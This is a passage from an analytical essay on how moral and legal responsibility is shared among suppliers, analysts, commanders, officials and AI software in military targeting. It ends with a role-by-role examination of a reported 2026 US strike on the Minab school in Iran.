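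A company could object to mass surveillance however well its product worked, but it might object to autonomous weapons partly because its product is unfit for the job. If a supplier concludes that its model is not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, it should at least tell the buyer and show the evidence, because its engineers know things about the model's failures that officers can't easily find out. Some philosophers think that once the supplier has done this, responsibility passes to the commander or state that goes ahead anyway.

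A warning may not always be enough. An engineer should not build a bridge with a 5-ton limit for a customer who says he will send 7-ton lorries across it every day. A software supplier may be in a similar position, because it often knows what the customer wants and may keep running and updating the product after the sale. If it supplies the product for a use that it expects to kill people wrongly, it knowingly contributes to those deaths.

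The government's best reply is that nobody elected the company, whereas officials answer to voters and courts for how the country fights. A commander also can't plan an operation around a tool that its maker might withdraw. This objection is strong when a supplier changes its terms without notice or switches off a system during a battle, but weaker when the supplier states beforehand what it will not sell, because the government can then buy elsewhere or build its own.

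A government may also stop buying from a company whose terms don't suit it. The label went further, and Gizmodo reported that it led other companies that work with the government to reconsider their contracts with Anthropic. Whatever the Pentagon's reasons, such a penalty could discourage suppliers from voicing doubts. That would be bad for officers, who have to rely on what suppliers tell them.

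A supplier might also reason that if it refuses, a rival will sell the same thing, so its refusal will save nobody. Members of a targeting team can reason the same way about each other.

### Three people who all say yes

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure how much one person's act mattered when several people contributed. An act is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it. If an act is a cause of the outcome but not decisive, we count the fewest other things that would have to change to make it decisive. Call this number k. Then

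degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1).

An act that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

If an analyst, a lawyer and an operator all approve a strike that kills civilians, each person's degree of responsibility depends on the rule for approving strikes.

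| Rule | k | Degree of each approver |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0 | 1 |
| Two of the three must approve | 1 | 1/2 |
| One approval is enough | 2 | 1/3 |

Under the first rule, any one of them could have stopped the strike. Under the last, the lawyer's approval would have been decisive only if both of the others had said no. In general, if n people all approve and the rule requires m approvals, n − m of the others would have to change their minds before any one person's approval became decisive, so each person's degree of responsibility is 1/(n − m + 1).

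Adding approvers therefore need not reduce anyone's responsibility. An army could add a fourth approver with a veto, or a fortieth, and everyone would still have degree 1. The degrees can add up to far more than 1 because they are not shares of a fixed total. Responsibility decreases when the rule requires fewer approvals than are available. An army can create such a rule by accident if it sends each rejected target to another officer until somebody approves it. Every officer can formally reject the target, but one approval is enough to authorize it.

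The measure also helps with the supplier who says a rival would have stepped in. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 or 1, depending on which hypothetical changes we allow, and Billy's is 0. The supplier is like Suzy, so the waiting rival may halve the supplier's degree of responsibility but can't reduce it to 0.

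According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it can miss differences in power. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives a case that we can adapt to targeting. Suppose that stopping a strike takes an objection from the lawyer and at least one of two analysts, and all three stay silent. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each would need one other person to object too. But the lawyer could stop the strike with either analyst, while each analyst would need the lawyer. The Shapley value, which averages over all the orders in which people could join a coalition, would give the lawyer 2/3 and each analyst 1/6.

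Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure ignores a person's intentions and alternatives. They give the example of President Truman, who was certainly a cause of the deaths at Hiroshima, though whether he acted wrongly depends partly on what else he could have done.

They account for knowledge separately, in what they call the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, averaged over the situations he or she considers possible. If only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, the marksman holding it has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. If nobody knows which rifle it is and each marksman thinks he is as likely as anyone to have it, all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

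Suppose an operator with a veto believes that her system misidentifies one target in twenty, and she expects the other approvers to say yes. Her degree of blame for killing the wrong people is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If one approval were enough, it would be 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. Now suppose the target is a warehouse, and an unread test report on her desk lists an error rate of one in five for warehouses. With a veto, her degree of blame is 0.05 based on what she believed and 0.2 based on what she should have believed.

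Chockler and Halpern do not say which of the two figures to use. They note that a lawyer would argue for using what a doctor should have known about a drug rather than what he did know. For a military operator, the choice depends on whether reading test reports was part of her role. Neither figure is enough to judge her decision, because a one-in-twenty risk might be reasonable when the target is a missile launcher in a desert but reckless when it is a house.

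### What it takes for one person to answer for everything

When approval from any one of three people is enough and all three approve, Chockler and Halpern assign each a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Under a stricter test, people are responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, so none of the three is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with two factories on a river. Each dumps 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, so neither factory could have saved them alone.

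Someone may still be responsible for the gap, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. Their example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible, but otherwise the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is. In the air force that never decided whose job it was to test for surrenders, the official who could have assigned the test is in the chair's position.

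Making decisions one after another can also shrink a responsibility gap. If the second factory knows that the first has not dumped anything, it can save the fish by holding back, so it is responsible if it dumps anyway. An army could get a similar effect by showing each approver what the earlier ones decided, though seeing two approvals might make the third person less careful.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) applies the strict test to American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president must order a launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. All three people are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have prevented it. But if the missiles stay in their silos when they should have been launched, nobody is responsible, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

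Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure avoids both kinds of gap only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, at some point one person could have settled the matter either way. In their example, a dean may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three. No member can settle it alone, but the dean could have, so she stays responsible for whatever the committee decides.

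Both papers also report an earlier theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups that judge an option against several criteria. A targeting board does this when it asks whether a building is a military objective and whether the expected harm is proportionate. Braham and van Hees proved that only a dictatorship excludes both responsibility gaps and fragmentation, in which, roughly, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

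An army that wants one person to answer for every strike as a whole has to let that person decide every strike. If it divides that power, it must accept either that nobody is responsible for some outcomes or that several people are each responsible for a part. Divided responsibility may be quite tolerable, because the lawyer can answer for the legal advice and the analyst for the identification, as long as investigators talk to both. Gaps in responsibility may also be tolerable, depending on which outcomes they cover. If three people can each veto a strike, somebody is always responsible for a strike that should not have happened, but there may be nobody responsible when a strike that should have happened did not. That gap still matters to soldiers waiting for air support.

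A commander who delegates to software is not always in the dean's position, because the dean had time to decide the question herself and a commander who receives hundreds of targets a day may not. Naumov and Tao add a condition about knowledge, using the example of a man called Bob who draws one of two straws. Bob is physically able to pick the long one but doesn't know which it is, so it would be odd to hold him responsible for picking the short one. An operator who can reject targets but has no way to tell good ones from bad ones is in the same position.

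### Moral crumple zones

People may nevertheless blame that operator. Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the person nearest it takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's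 management and design, but wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring the autopilot rather than flying by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever he lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning came back. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, though not on this plane, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

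Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but objects that their share of the blame exceeded their share of the control. She traces part of this mismatch to formal rules. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft however much of the flying a computer does. An autopilot also counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that is officially the pilot's.

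An army could unintentionally write a rule that concentrates responsibility on the person who approves a strike. If a targeting system counts as safe because a person approves every strike, each wrongful strike looks like that person's failure. Longo cites Ben Green's argument that requiring a human in the loop may encourage people to approve decisions without scrutiny and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

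Not every operator becomes a crumple zone. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because the technicians could learn of an overdose only from patients' reports of pain. So crumple zones are more likely to appear soon after a well-publicised accident that the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent.

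Military cases only partly fit Elish's idea of a crumple zone. The crew of the *Vincennes* were blamed in early leaks, but neither their attack nor the Kabul drone strike led to lasting punishment. The Israeli military, however, dismissed two officers over the attack on the World Central Kitchen cars. The accidents Elish studied endangered or killed people whom newspapers at home cared about, so the public wanted someone to blame. When a strike kills foreigners and few people at home ask questions, perhaps no one is blamed. A lieutenant is probably most at risk of taking the blame when a strike causes a scandal and the army needs to name someone quickly.

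### Fewer people, more weapons

Automation also concentrates responsibility by removing people who used to share the work. For example, an American corps used Maven to do with about twenty people what once took a cell with over two thousand support staff. The two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but if they are roughly comparable, each of the twenty accounts for about a hundred times as much of the result as someone in the old cell.

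On Chockler and Halpern's measure, dismissing people who had vetoes does not raise the degree of responsibility of those who stay, since theirs was already 1. But each remaining person has to answer for more strikes and has fewer colleagues who might catch a mistake. People at the companies that build and maintain the software may also, in a sense, have replaced the dismissed staff. If so, buying the software has spread responsibility to people outside the army while concentrating it among fewer people inside.

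Drone swarms take this further by letting one person supervise many weapons. If an operator is in charge of twenty armed drones and each proposes an attack every ten minutes, she has to judge 120 proposals an hour, or one every 30 seconds. Twenty separate operators would have ten minutes for each proposal. If every attack needs her approval, her degree of responsibility for each one is 1, the same as theirs would be. But much of the blame for her mistakes belongs to whoever set the pace, as it did with the lieutenant who had twenty seconds per target.

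With some planned systems, it may be unclear who was in control at a given moment. Longo describes "adaptive autonomy", in which software estimates the operator's workload from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, and shifts tasks between her and the swarm. She may not understand why the swarm has taken over a task or handed it back. If it takes over because she is overloaded, she is also less able to notice what it does next. Longo recommends telling operators which role they currently have. The swarm would also need to record every change of control for investigators, or the operator might have to answer for an attack made while the software had control.

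### Who feels responsible and whom others blame

People who feel responsible for an act are probably more careful about it, so it matters whether people in a chain of command still feel responsible. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, tested young women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In each of 60 trials, the agent pressed one of two keys. One key gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five euro cents, and the other did neither. In one condition, the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander told the agent which key to press, and both earned money from each shock.

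Afterwards the participants rated how responsible they had felt. The average was 89 percent for agents who chose freely, 41 percent for agents under orders and 81.5 percent for commanders. The difference between commanders and free agents could have been due to chance. On this measure, responsibility moved from the person who obeyed to the person who gave the order, as armies assume. The participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they gave as free agents (29.2).

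The researchers also measured people's sense of having caused an effect indirectly. The delay between an action and its effect seems shorter to people when they act voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of having caused the effect. Each key press produced a tone after a short delay, which agents estimated at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders estimated 477 milliseconds when they gave orders to hurt someone and 475 when they only watched, so by this measure giving the orders did not strengthen their sense of having caused the effect.

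Commanders said they felt responsible, perhaps partly because they knew they should, but their sense of time showed no sign of it. The timing result is suggestive at best, since the study had 35 participants and the measure is indirect. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, a later study by Caspar's group, found that people who merely passed on an order had about the same sense of agency as those who gave it. People in both roles differed from the person who delivered the shock in their empathy for the victim's pain. Targeting has many intermediaries of this kind, such as the officer who forwards a list of targets.

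More encouragingly, Oimann and Salatino describe an experiment in which commanders rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person. Perhaps they realised that the robot could not share the responsibility. Oimann and Salatino also point out that armies already hold commanders responsible for human subordinates, whatever the commanders feel. But if a commander feels no responsibility, the army has more reason to build in checks that don't depend on conscience.

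Other people's judgments of responsibility matter too, because they influence whom armies and courts pursue. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave Sparrow's case to 307 people: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In their version, a general sends the aircraft. About half of the participants read that its pilot was a man, and the rest read that the pilot was an AI system that could make its own decisions. All of them then rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

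Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But the AI's average rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and about at the middle in Japan, so they did not treat it as a mere tool. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. Oimann and Salatino say that the Japanese participants judged the general the same in both cases, but the published figures show a clear difference. Even so, the general who sent the AI was blamed less than the human pilot.

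The average responsibility assigned to the general and pilot together did not differ detectably between the two versions. People seem to have assigned roughly the same total, but shifted some of it from the pilot to the general when the pilot was a machine. That partly supports those who want to hold commanders responsible for what machines do. But assigning responsibility to the AI doesn't help the soldiers' families, because an AI can't apologise, resign or pay compensation. Kneer and Christen worry that a manufacturer or army could exploit people's tendency to hold AI responsible by encouraging them to blame the machine.

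The study does not test for moral crumple zones, because nobody in the story supervises the aircraft. If the story had included a lieutenant with an abort button, some of the general's responsibility might have shifted to her.

### Three ways to share it out

Some philosophers try to work out how the many people who contribute to an attack should share responsibility for it. Seumas Miller (2025) argues for joint responsibility. For example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone films him, analysts study the pictures, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. According to Miller, each of these people is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the killing, including the analysts who only studied the pictures. Miller adds that armies can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning roles, for instance by making the analysts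 jointly responsible for identifying the target correctly.

Joint responsibility works well for the drone crew, who know about one another and share the aim of killing the man only if he really is burying a bomb. It works less well for the data supplier, who did not share that aim or know that the crew existed. A company that forbids the use of its product in autonomous weapons does not share the aim of an army that uses it in one anyway. Miller says that designers and manufacturers share responsibility if they knew that a weapon's results were unpredictable. That seems right, but mainly because of what they knew rather than because they acted together. Joint responsibility can also produce what Jiang and Naumov call a "circle of blame", in which each member of the group blames the next.

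Schulzke's distributed responsibility instead gives each level of the hierarchy its own share. Longo presents a similar idea as a table of roles. Interface engineers are responsible for whether the screen shows uncertainty accurately, operators for when they step in, commanders for the mission's aims and the risks they accept, and the organisation for training and for how it assigns the roles. Each role has its own form of accountability, such as design reviews, mission logs or audits.

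This is the most useful of the three for an investigator, who could take the table and ask each person about their own part. But it covers only the tasks that somebody thought to list. If no entry mentions surrenders, everyone in the table can truthfully say they did their job. The table therefore needs someone whose task is to look for what is missing from it, in effect giving that person second-order responsibility.

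Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, gives institutions, and ultimately the state, the main task of resolving these gaps. He thinks it is unfair to make a commander fully responsible for a drone that clears a building faster than anyone can follow. He wants institutions to assign different kinds of accountability separately instead of asking who is responsible. The manufacturer might owe the victims compensation, the commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might face prosecution. To find a fair division, Smith borrows the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose the rules without knowing whether they will be the lieutenant, the general, the minister or the head of the company. Nobody would then agree to rules that let powerful people escape accountability while the lieutenant takes the blame.

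Smith's view explains why a good account of responsibility should extend beyond the army. He describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to help shape doctrine and purchases. The simulations contain no civilians, so their designers never have to think about civilian deaths. Smith's view also allows the state to act in its own name. He mentions the argument that atonement for wrongs in war has to be collective, since individual soldiers can't apologise and make reparations to every victim.

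But if a person is responsible whenever a fair institution holds them responsible, then "responsible" means something like "liable", and an officer can be liable without being blameworthy. The real rules will also come from ministers and generals who know which positions they hold and could favor themselves, so outsiders need some power over the result.

Smith's veil is also limited because it covers only the people who oversee, design, test and use the weapon, which leaves out the surrendering soldiers and the families in the warehouse. If the people choosing the rules also had to consider that the weapon might kill them, they would care less about sharing burdens fairly among officials. They would probably want someone with the power to stop a bad strike, a named person who has to explain it to their relatives, and a state that pays compensation without first making the relatives work out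 which of the many people involved was at fault.

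## The 2026 strike on the Minab school, role by role

The relatives of the children who died at a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, face much the same problem. American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry, so the public account of what went wrong comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. That account identifies the roles that mattered, but seldom the people who held them.

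### The school and the dead

The school building used to be part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, and the watchtowers came down. In the same years the site gained three entrances for the public, blue and pink walls, and markings for a sports field in the yard. The school also had an online presence for years.

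When the war began, teachers started calling parents to collect their children. According to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, many of the bereaved parents had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022 found that the first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026).

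The early death tolls were higher than the later ones. In March, Iranian officials said that 168 children had died, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026), while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a total of at least 175 dead. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Seventy-three of the pupils were boys, although the school was described in early reports as a girls' school. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The UN mission reported at least 156 deaths.

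### How the school stayed on the target list

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed a change at the site and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target."

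The wrong label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the target database. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, reportedly relied on that label when they prepared the strike.

In July, CNN's sources added that the target-development software contained alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that senior officials ignored these alerts. Harici, a Turkish outlet, reports that they did so to "speed things up" and that commanders approved the school as a target under these conditions.

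In September, Bloomberg published a further account based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these people said the Maven system had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day. They also said some Centcom personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had never assessed the site.

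The UN mission concluded that the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact. Someone therefore aimed at the building, but the finding does not establish that anyone involved knew it was a school.

### The dispute over AI's part

Many critics blamed AI within days. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, disagreed, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These sources thought the base was a deliberate target from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. On this account, the people who built the list missed changes in satellite photographs and overlooked public information about the school. In March, officials also told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was a common human error and unlikely to have resulted from new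 technology.

Bloomberg's sources agreed that the record was wrong. They added that Maven had turned it into a recommendation, in a process that took minutes instead of hours, and that people had then trusted the recommendation. Erfan (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline goes well beyond what they said. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything, and the sources also mentioned old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts.

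The two accounts are mostly compatible. If a database lists a school as a naval facility, software that ranks targets from that database may well rank the school as one, and a paper list would have contained the same mistake. But Maven may have reduced the time people spent on each file, and they may have taken its recommendation as a sign that somebody had already checked, which would be automation bias. Bloomberg's sources probably deserve more weight on this point than the officials who spoke in March, because the investigation had barely started then. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and an official may find it easier to admit trusting software too much than deciding to skip a check.

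Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information than people, and a simple internet search would have found the school. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the AI system that Centcom used repeated the mistake. Whether software catches such an error depends on what information people connect it to. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine.

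In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't settle whether the person had good grounds for the decision.

### The analysts

An analyst's role is to notice what has changed and tell the people who need to know. The analyst who flagged the site in 2019 noticed the change and tried to report it, and so seems not to be to blame for the strike. This judgment might change slightly if the inquiry finds that the analyst knew notes in this tool never reached the target database, because the role would then probably have required a phone call as well.

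The people who reviewed the building later have more to explain. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to 2019. By then, the fence, the entrances and the sports field had been there for about three years or more, and the first analyst noticed the changes that same year. If these reports are accurate, the age of the imagery cannot by itself explain the mistake.

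Albergotti is more sympathetic to the reviewers. He calls the changes subtle and says that people who didn't compare newer photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. How much the reviewers are to blame depends partly on what their superiors had asked them to do. Confirming only that the building was still standing is a different job from confirming what it was used for. In either case, the reviewers are answerable for what they checked, and the inquiry should establish what that was.

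### The owner of the database

The Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for keeping the target records accurate and making sure corrections reached them. Its main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. The agency is replacing it with a more automated system, MARS, but is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years old, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

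The agency is therefore clearly answerable. It knew its records could be badly out of date, and at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the one that mattered. When Bloomberg asked about these problems, a spokesperson barely addressed them, referring in general terms to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

Blaming any particular official is harder there because several directors, budget officers and contractors may each have caused part of the delay, which is a typical problem of many hands. An official who asked for money to connect the databases and didn't get it would have a good excuse, but one who read the 2020 findings and did nothing would not.

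The agency can also point out that, according to Harici, both MIDB and MARS indicated when information needed updating before use. Like a weight limit posted on a bridge, such a warning makes the person who ignores it responsible. But a warning is useful only if it is fairly rare. If most of the records for Iran carried the same alert, officers would have learned to click past it, and the agency should have expected that. The inquiry could settle this by counting how many of those records carried the alert.

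### The target developers

Target developers had to make sure the file was still correct, which would not have been hard. Albergotti mentions a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Human reviewers would also normally have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare satellite images from different dates, but it is unclear whether they did.

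It is also unclear whether anyone vetted the target, a step that US doctrine makes optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

CNN's sources blamed the rush to designate targets in the war's opening days, but this is a weak excuse for a strike on the first morning. If the base was a deliberate target, as Albergotti's sources believe, it had probably been on file for years. The US and Israel also chose when to start the war, so they caused any rush their staff faced.

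The people who prepared the file don't necessarily deserve the blame. A junior officer who had a few seconds for each target, and whose superior had overridden the alerts, would be in the same position as the lieutenant who had no time to check her warehouse. An officer who had weeks to prepare and dismissed the alert himself would be to blame. CNN's sources say senior officers bypassed the warnings, which suggests that those officers bear more of the fault. It isn't known whether their juniors saw the alerts or objected.

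Jack Shanahan is a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's original AI project, also called Maven. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If officers failed to recognize the school because this decline had left them inexperienced, they have a better excuse, and the people who ran the armed forces during those decades should explain why the career declined.

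### The commander who approved the target

A commander made the final decision, so whoever approved the school as a target is answerable for it, even if the staff supplied faulty information. That officer should be able to tell the families why the building was on the list and what checks took place. The reports refer to "commanders" without identifying them.

Whether the officer is also to blame depends on what he or she knew. No commander can personally research a thousand buildings, so a commander who received a file with no sign of a skipped check could reasonably have relied on it. Relying on it would have been unreasonable if the commander knew that staff were bypassing alerts, and a commander who told them to do so would be more to blame than the staff. Shanahan said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. This seems right about the headquarters as a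 whole, but we can't infer from it which officers failed.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to an Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. EconoTimes names a different crime, attacking a civilian object, but the Associated Press quotes the UN's own statement. The finding is not legally binding, and it concerns a country, so a court would still have to decide whether any individual was guilty.

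Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to take precautions was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeteers either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. That conclusion seems too strong, because an officer who carelessly believed the label did not consciously accept a risk that had never occurred to him, though he may still have been negligent. Human Rights Watch (2026) asks a better question, namely whether those responsible should have known that there was a school on the site and that it would be full before midday.

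The Asser Institute's argument is stronger against anyone who deliberately bypassed the alerts, because that person had been told that the intelligence might be wrong. Prosecutors would still have to show that the person recognised a serious risk to civilians, not just a chance that an entry on a long list was out of date. If the attack was an honest mistake, command responsibility would add little, as with the earlier mistaken strikes.

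### The officials who cut the civilian-harm staff

The American military used to have larger teams working to limit harm to civilians. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), these teams helped to draw up no-strike lists that included schools, told planners where many civilians were likely to be, and sometimes suggested smaller weapons. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to plan for civilian harm in more depth and ended it in 2025. Centcom's team lost nine of its ten members, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. A US official told NPR that the reduction resulted from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision to scale back the work.

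A defense secretary doesn't have to examine individual buildings, and may decide that some staff are unnecessary. But the role includes giving commanders the means to fight lawfully. Someone who removes a check on targeting should first find out which errors it was catching and arrange for someone else to catch them.

It is uncertain whether a full team would have saved the school. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, but they were referring to American operations in general. The specialists might have relied on the same faulty database, but they would have been looking for civilians, and this school was easy to find. Suppose they had 20 working days to examine 1,000 targets. Ten people could have done it by examining five targets a day each, whereas the one remaining person would have had to examine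 50 a day.

So the cuts removed a reasonable chance of catching the mistake. Hegseth is answerable for the cuts, and any official who decided that the remaining specialist would not assess the site is answerable for that decision. Their blame depends on what they knew, and the inquiry should establish whether anyone warned them that the cuts would leave targets unchecked. These teams existed to prevent mistakes like overlooking a school, so it would be hard to call the result unforeseeable.

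Besides cutting staff, the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). An assistant may help an overstretched office, but it will not provide an independent check if it draws on the same records as the targeting software.

### The companies

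Palantir was responsible for building Maven so that users could see what its recommendations were based on, and for telling the Pentagon about its limits. The most important unknown about Palantir is whether the alert about old intelligence appeared beside Maven's recommendation. If it did, the users ignored it. If officers could see it only in another program, someone working in Maven might have seen a recommended target without being told that the label was years old. Palantir would then be answerable for the design, along with the officials who accepted it. Whether Palantir or the officials were to blame would depend on whether they knew that Maven would not show the alert.

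Air Force Times quotes Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The figures are old, and they measure how well objects were recognised, not how well anyone judged whether a database entry was still true. But they gave the Pentagon a reason not to treat Maven's output as already verified.

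The role of Anthropic's model, Claude, is even less clear. The Decoder says Claude worked within Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says it doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) describes it as only one part of a larger system, which Google began and then abandoned in 2018 because its employees objected. According to Albergotti, Claude scans and summarises documents. If it summarised a file on the base and left out a mention of the school, Anthropic should help investigators find out why. But the Asser Institute notes that the strike may not have involved Claude at all, so there is no basis yet for blaming Anthropic. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented this use, because people approved the target.

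### Who has answered so far

Nobody in the US government seems to have publicly accepted responsibility. According to Harici, President Trump first suggested that Iran might have carried out the attack, and later said that responsibility might never be determined. In March, Hegseth said that the Pentagon was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians. Airwars reports that, as of June, the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) claims that US officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. Press TV is Iranian state media, but it attributes the claim to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. If the claim is true, the president's suggestion about Iran was a failure of answerability, either by him or by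 the people who should have corrected him.

The UN mission called for full compensation for the victims, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports. In response, a White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The Pentagon has not announced any disciplinary action. After the Kabul strike, it at least admitted its mistake the following month.

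The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. But it delayed a review of the intelligence, CNN reported (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, The Jerusalem Post). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to provide a publication date by the 26th. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October, and the findings do not seem to have appeared since.

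The delay matters more because Hegseth runs the department that controls the findings, and the investigators reportedly identified his decision to cut the civilian-harm staff as one of the causes.

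## Rules and procedures that tie responsibility to roles

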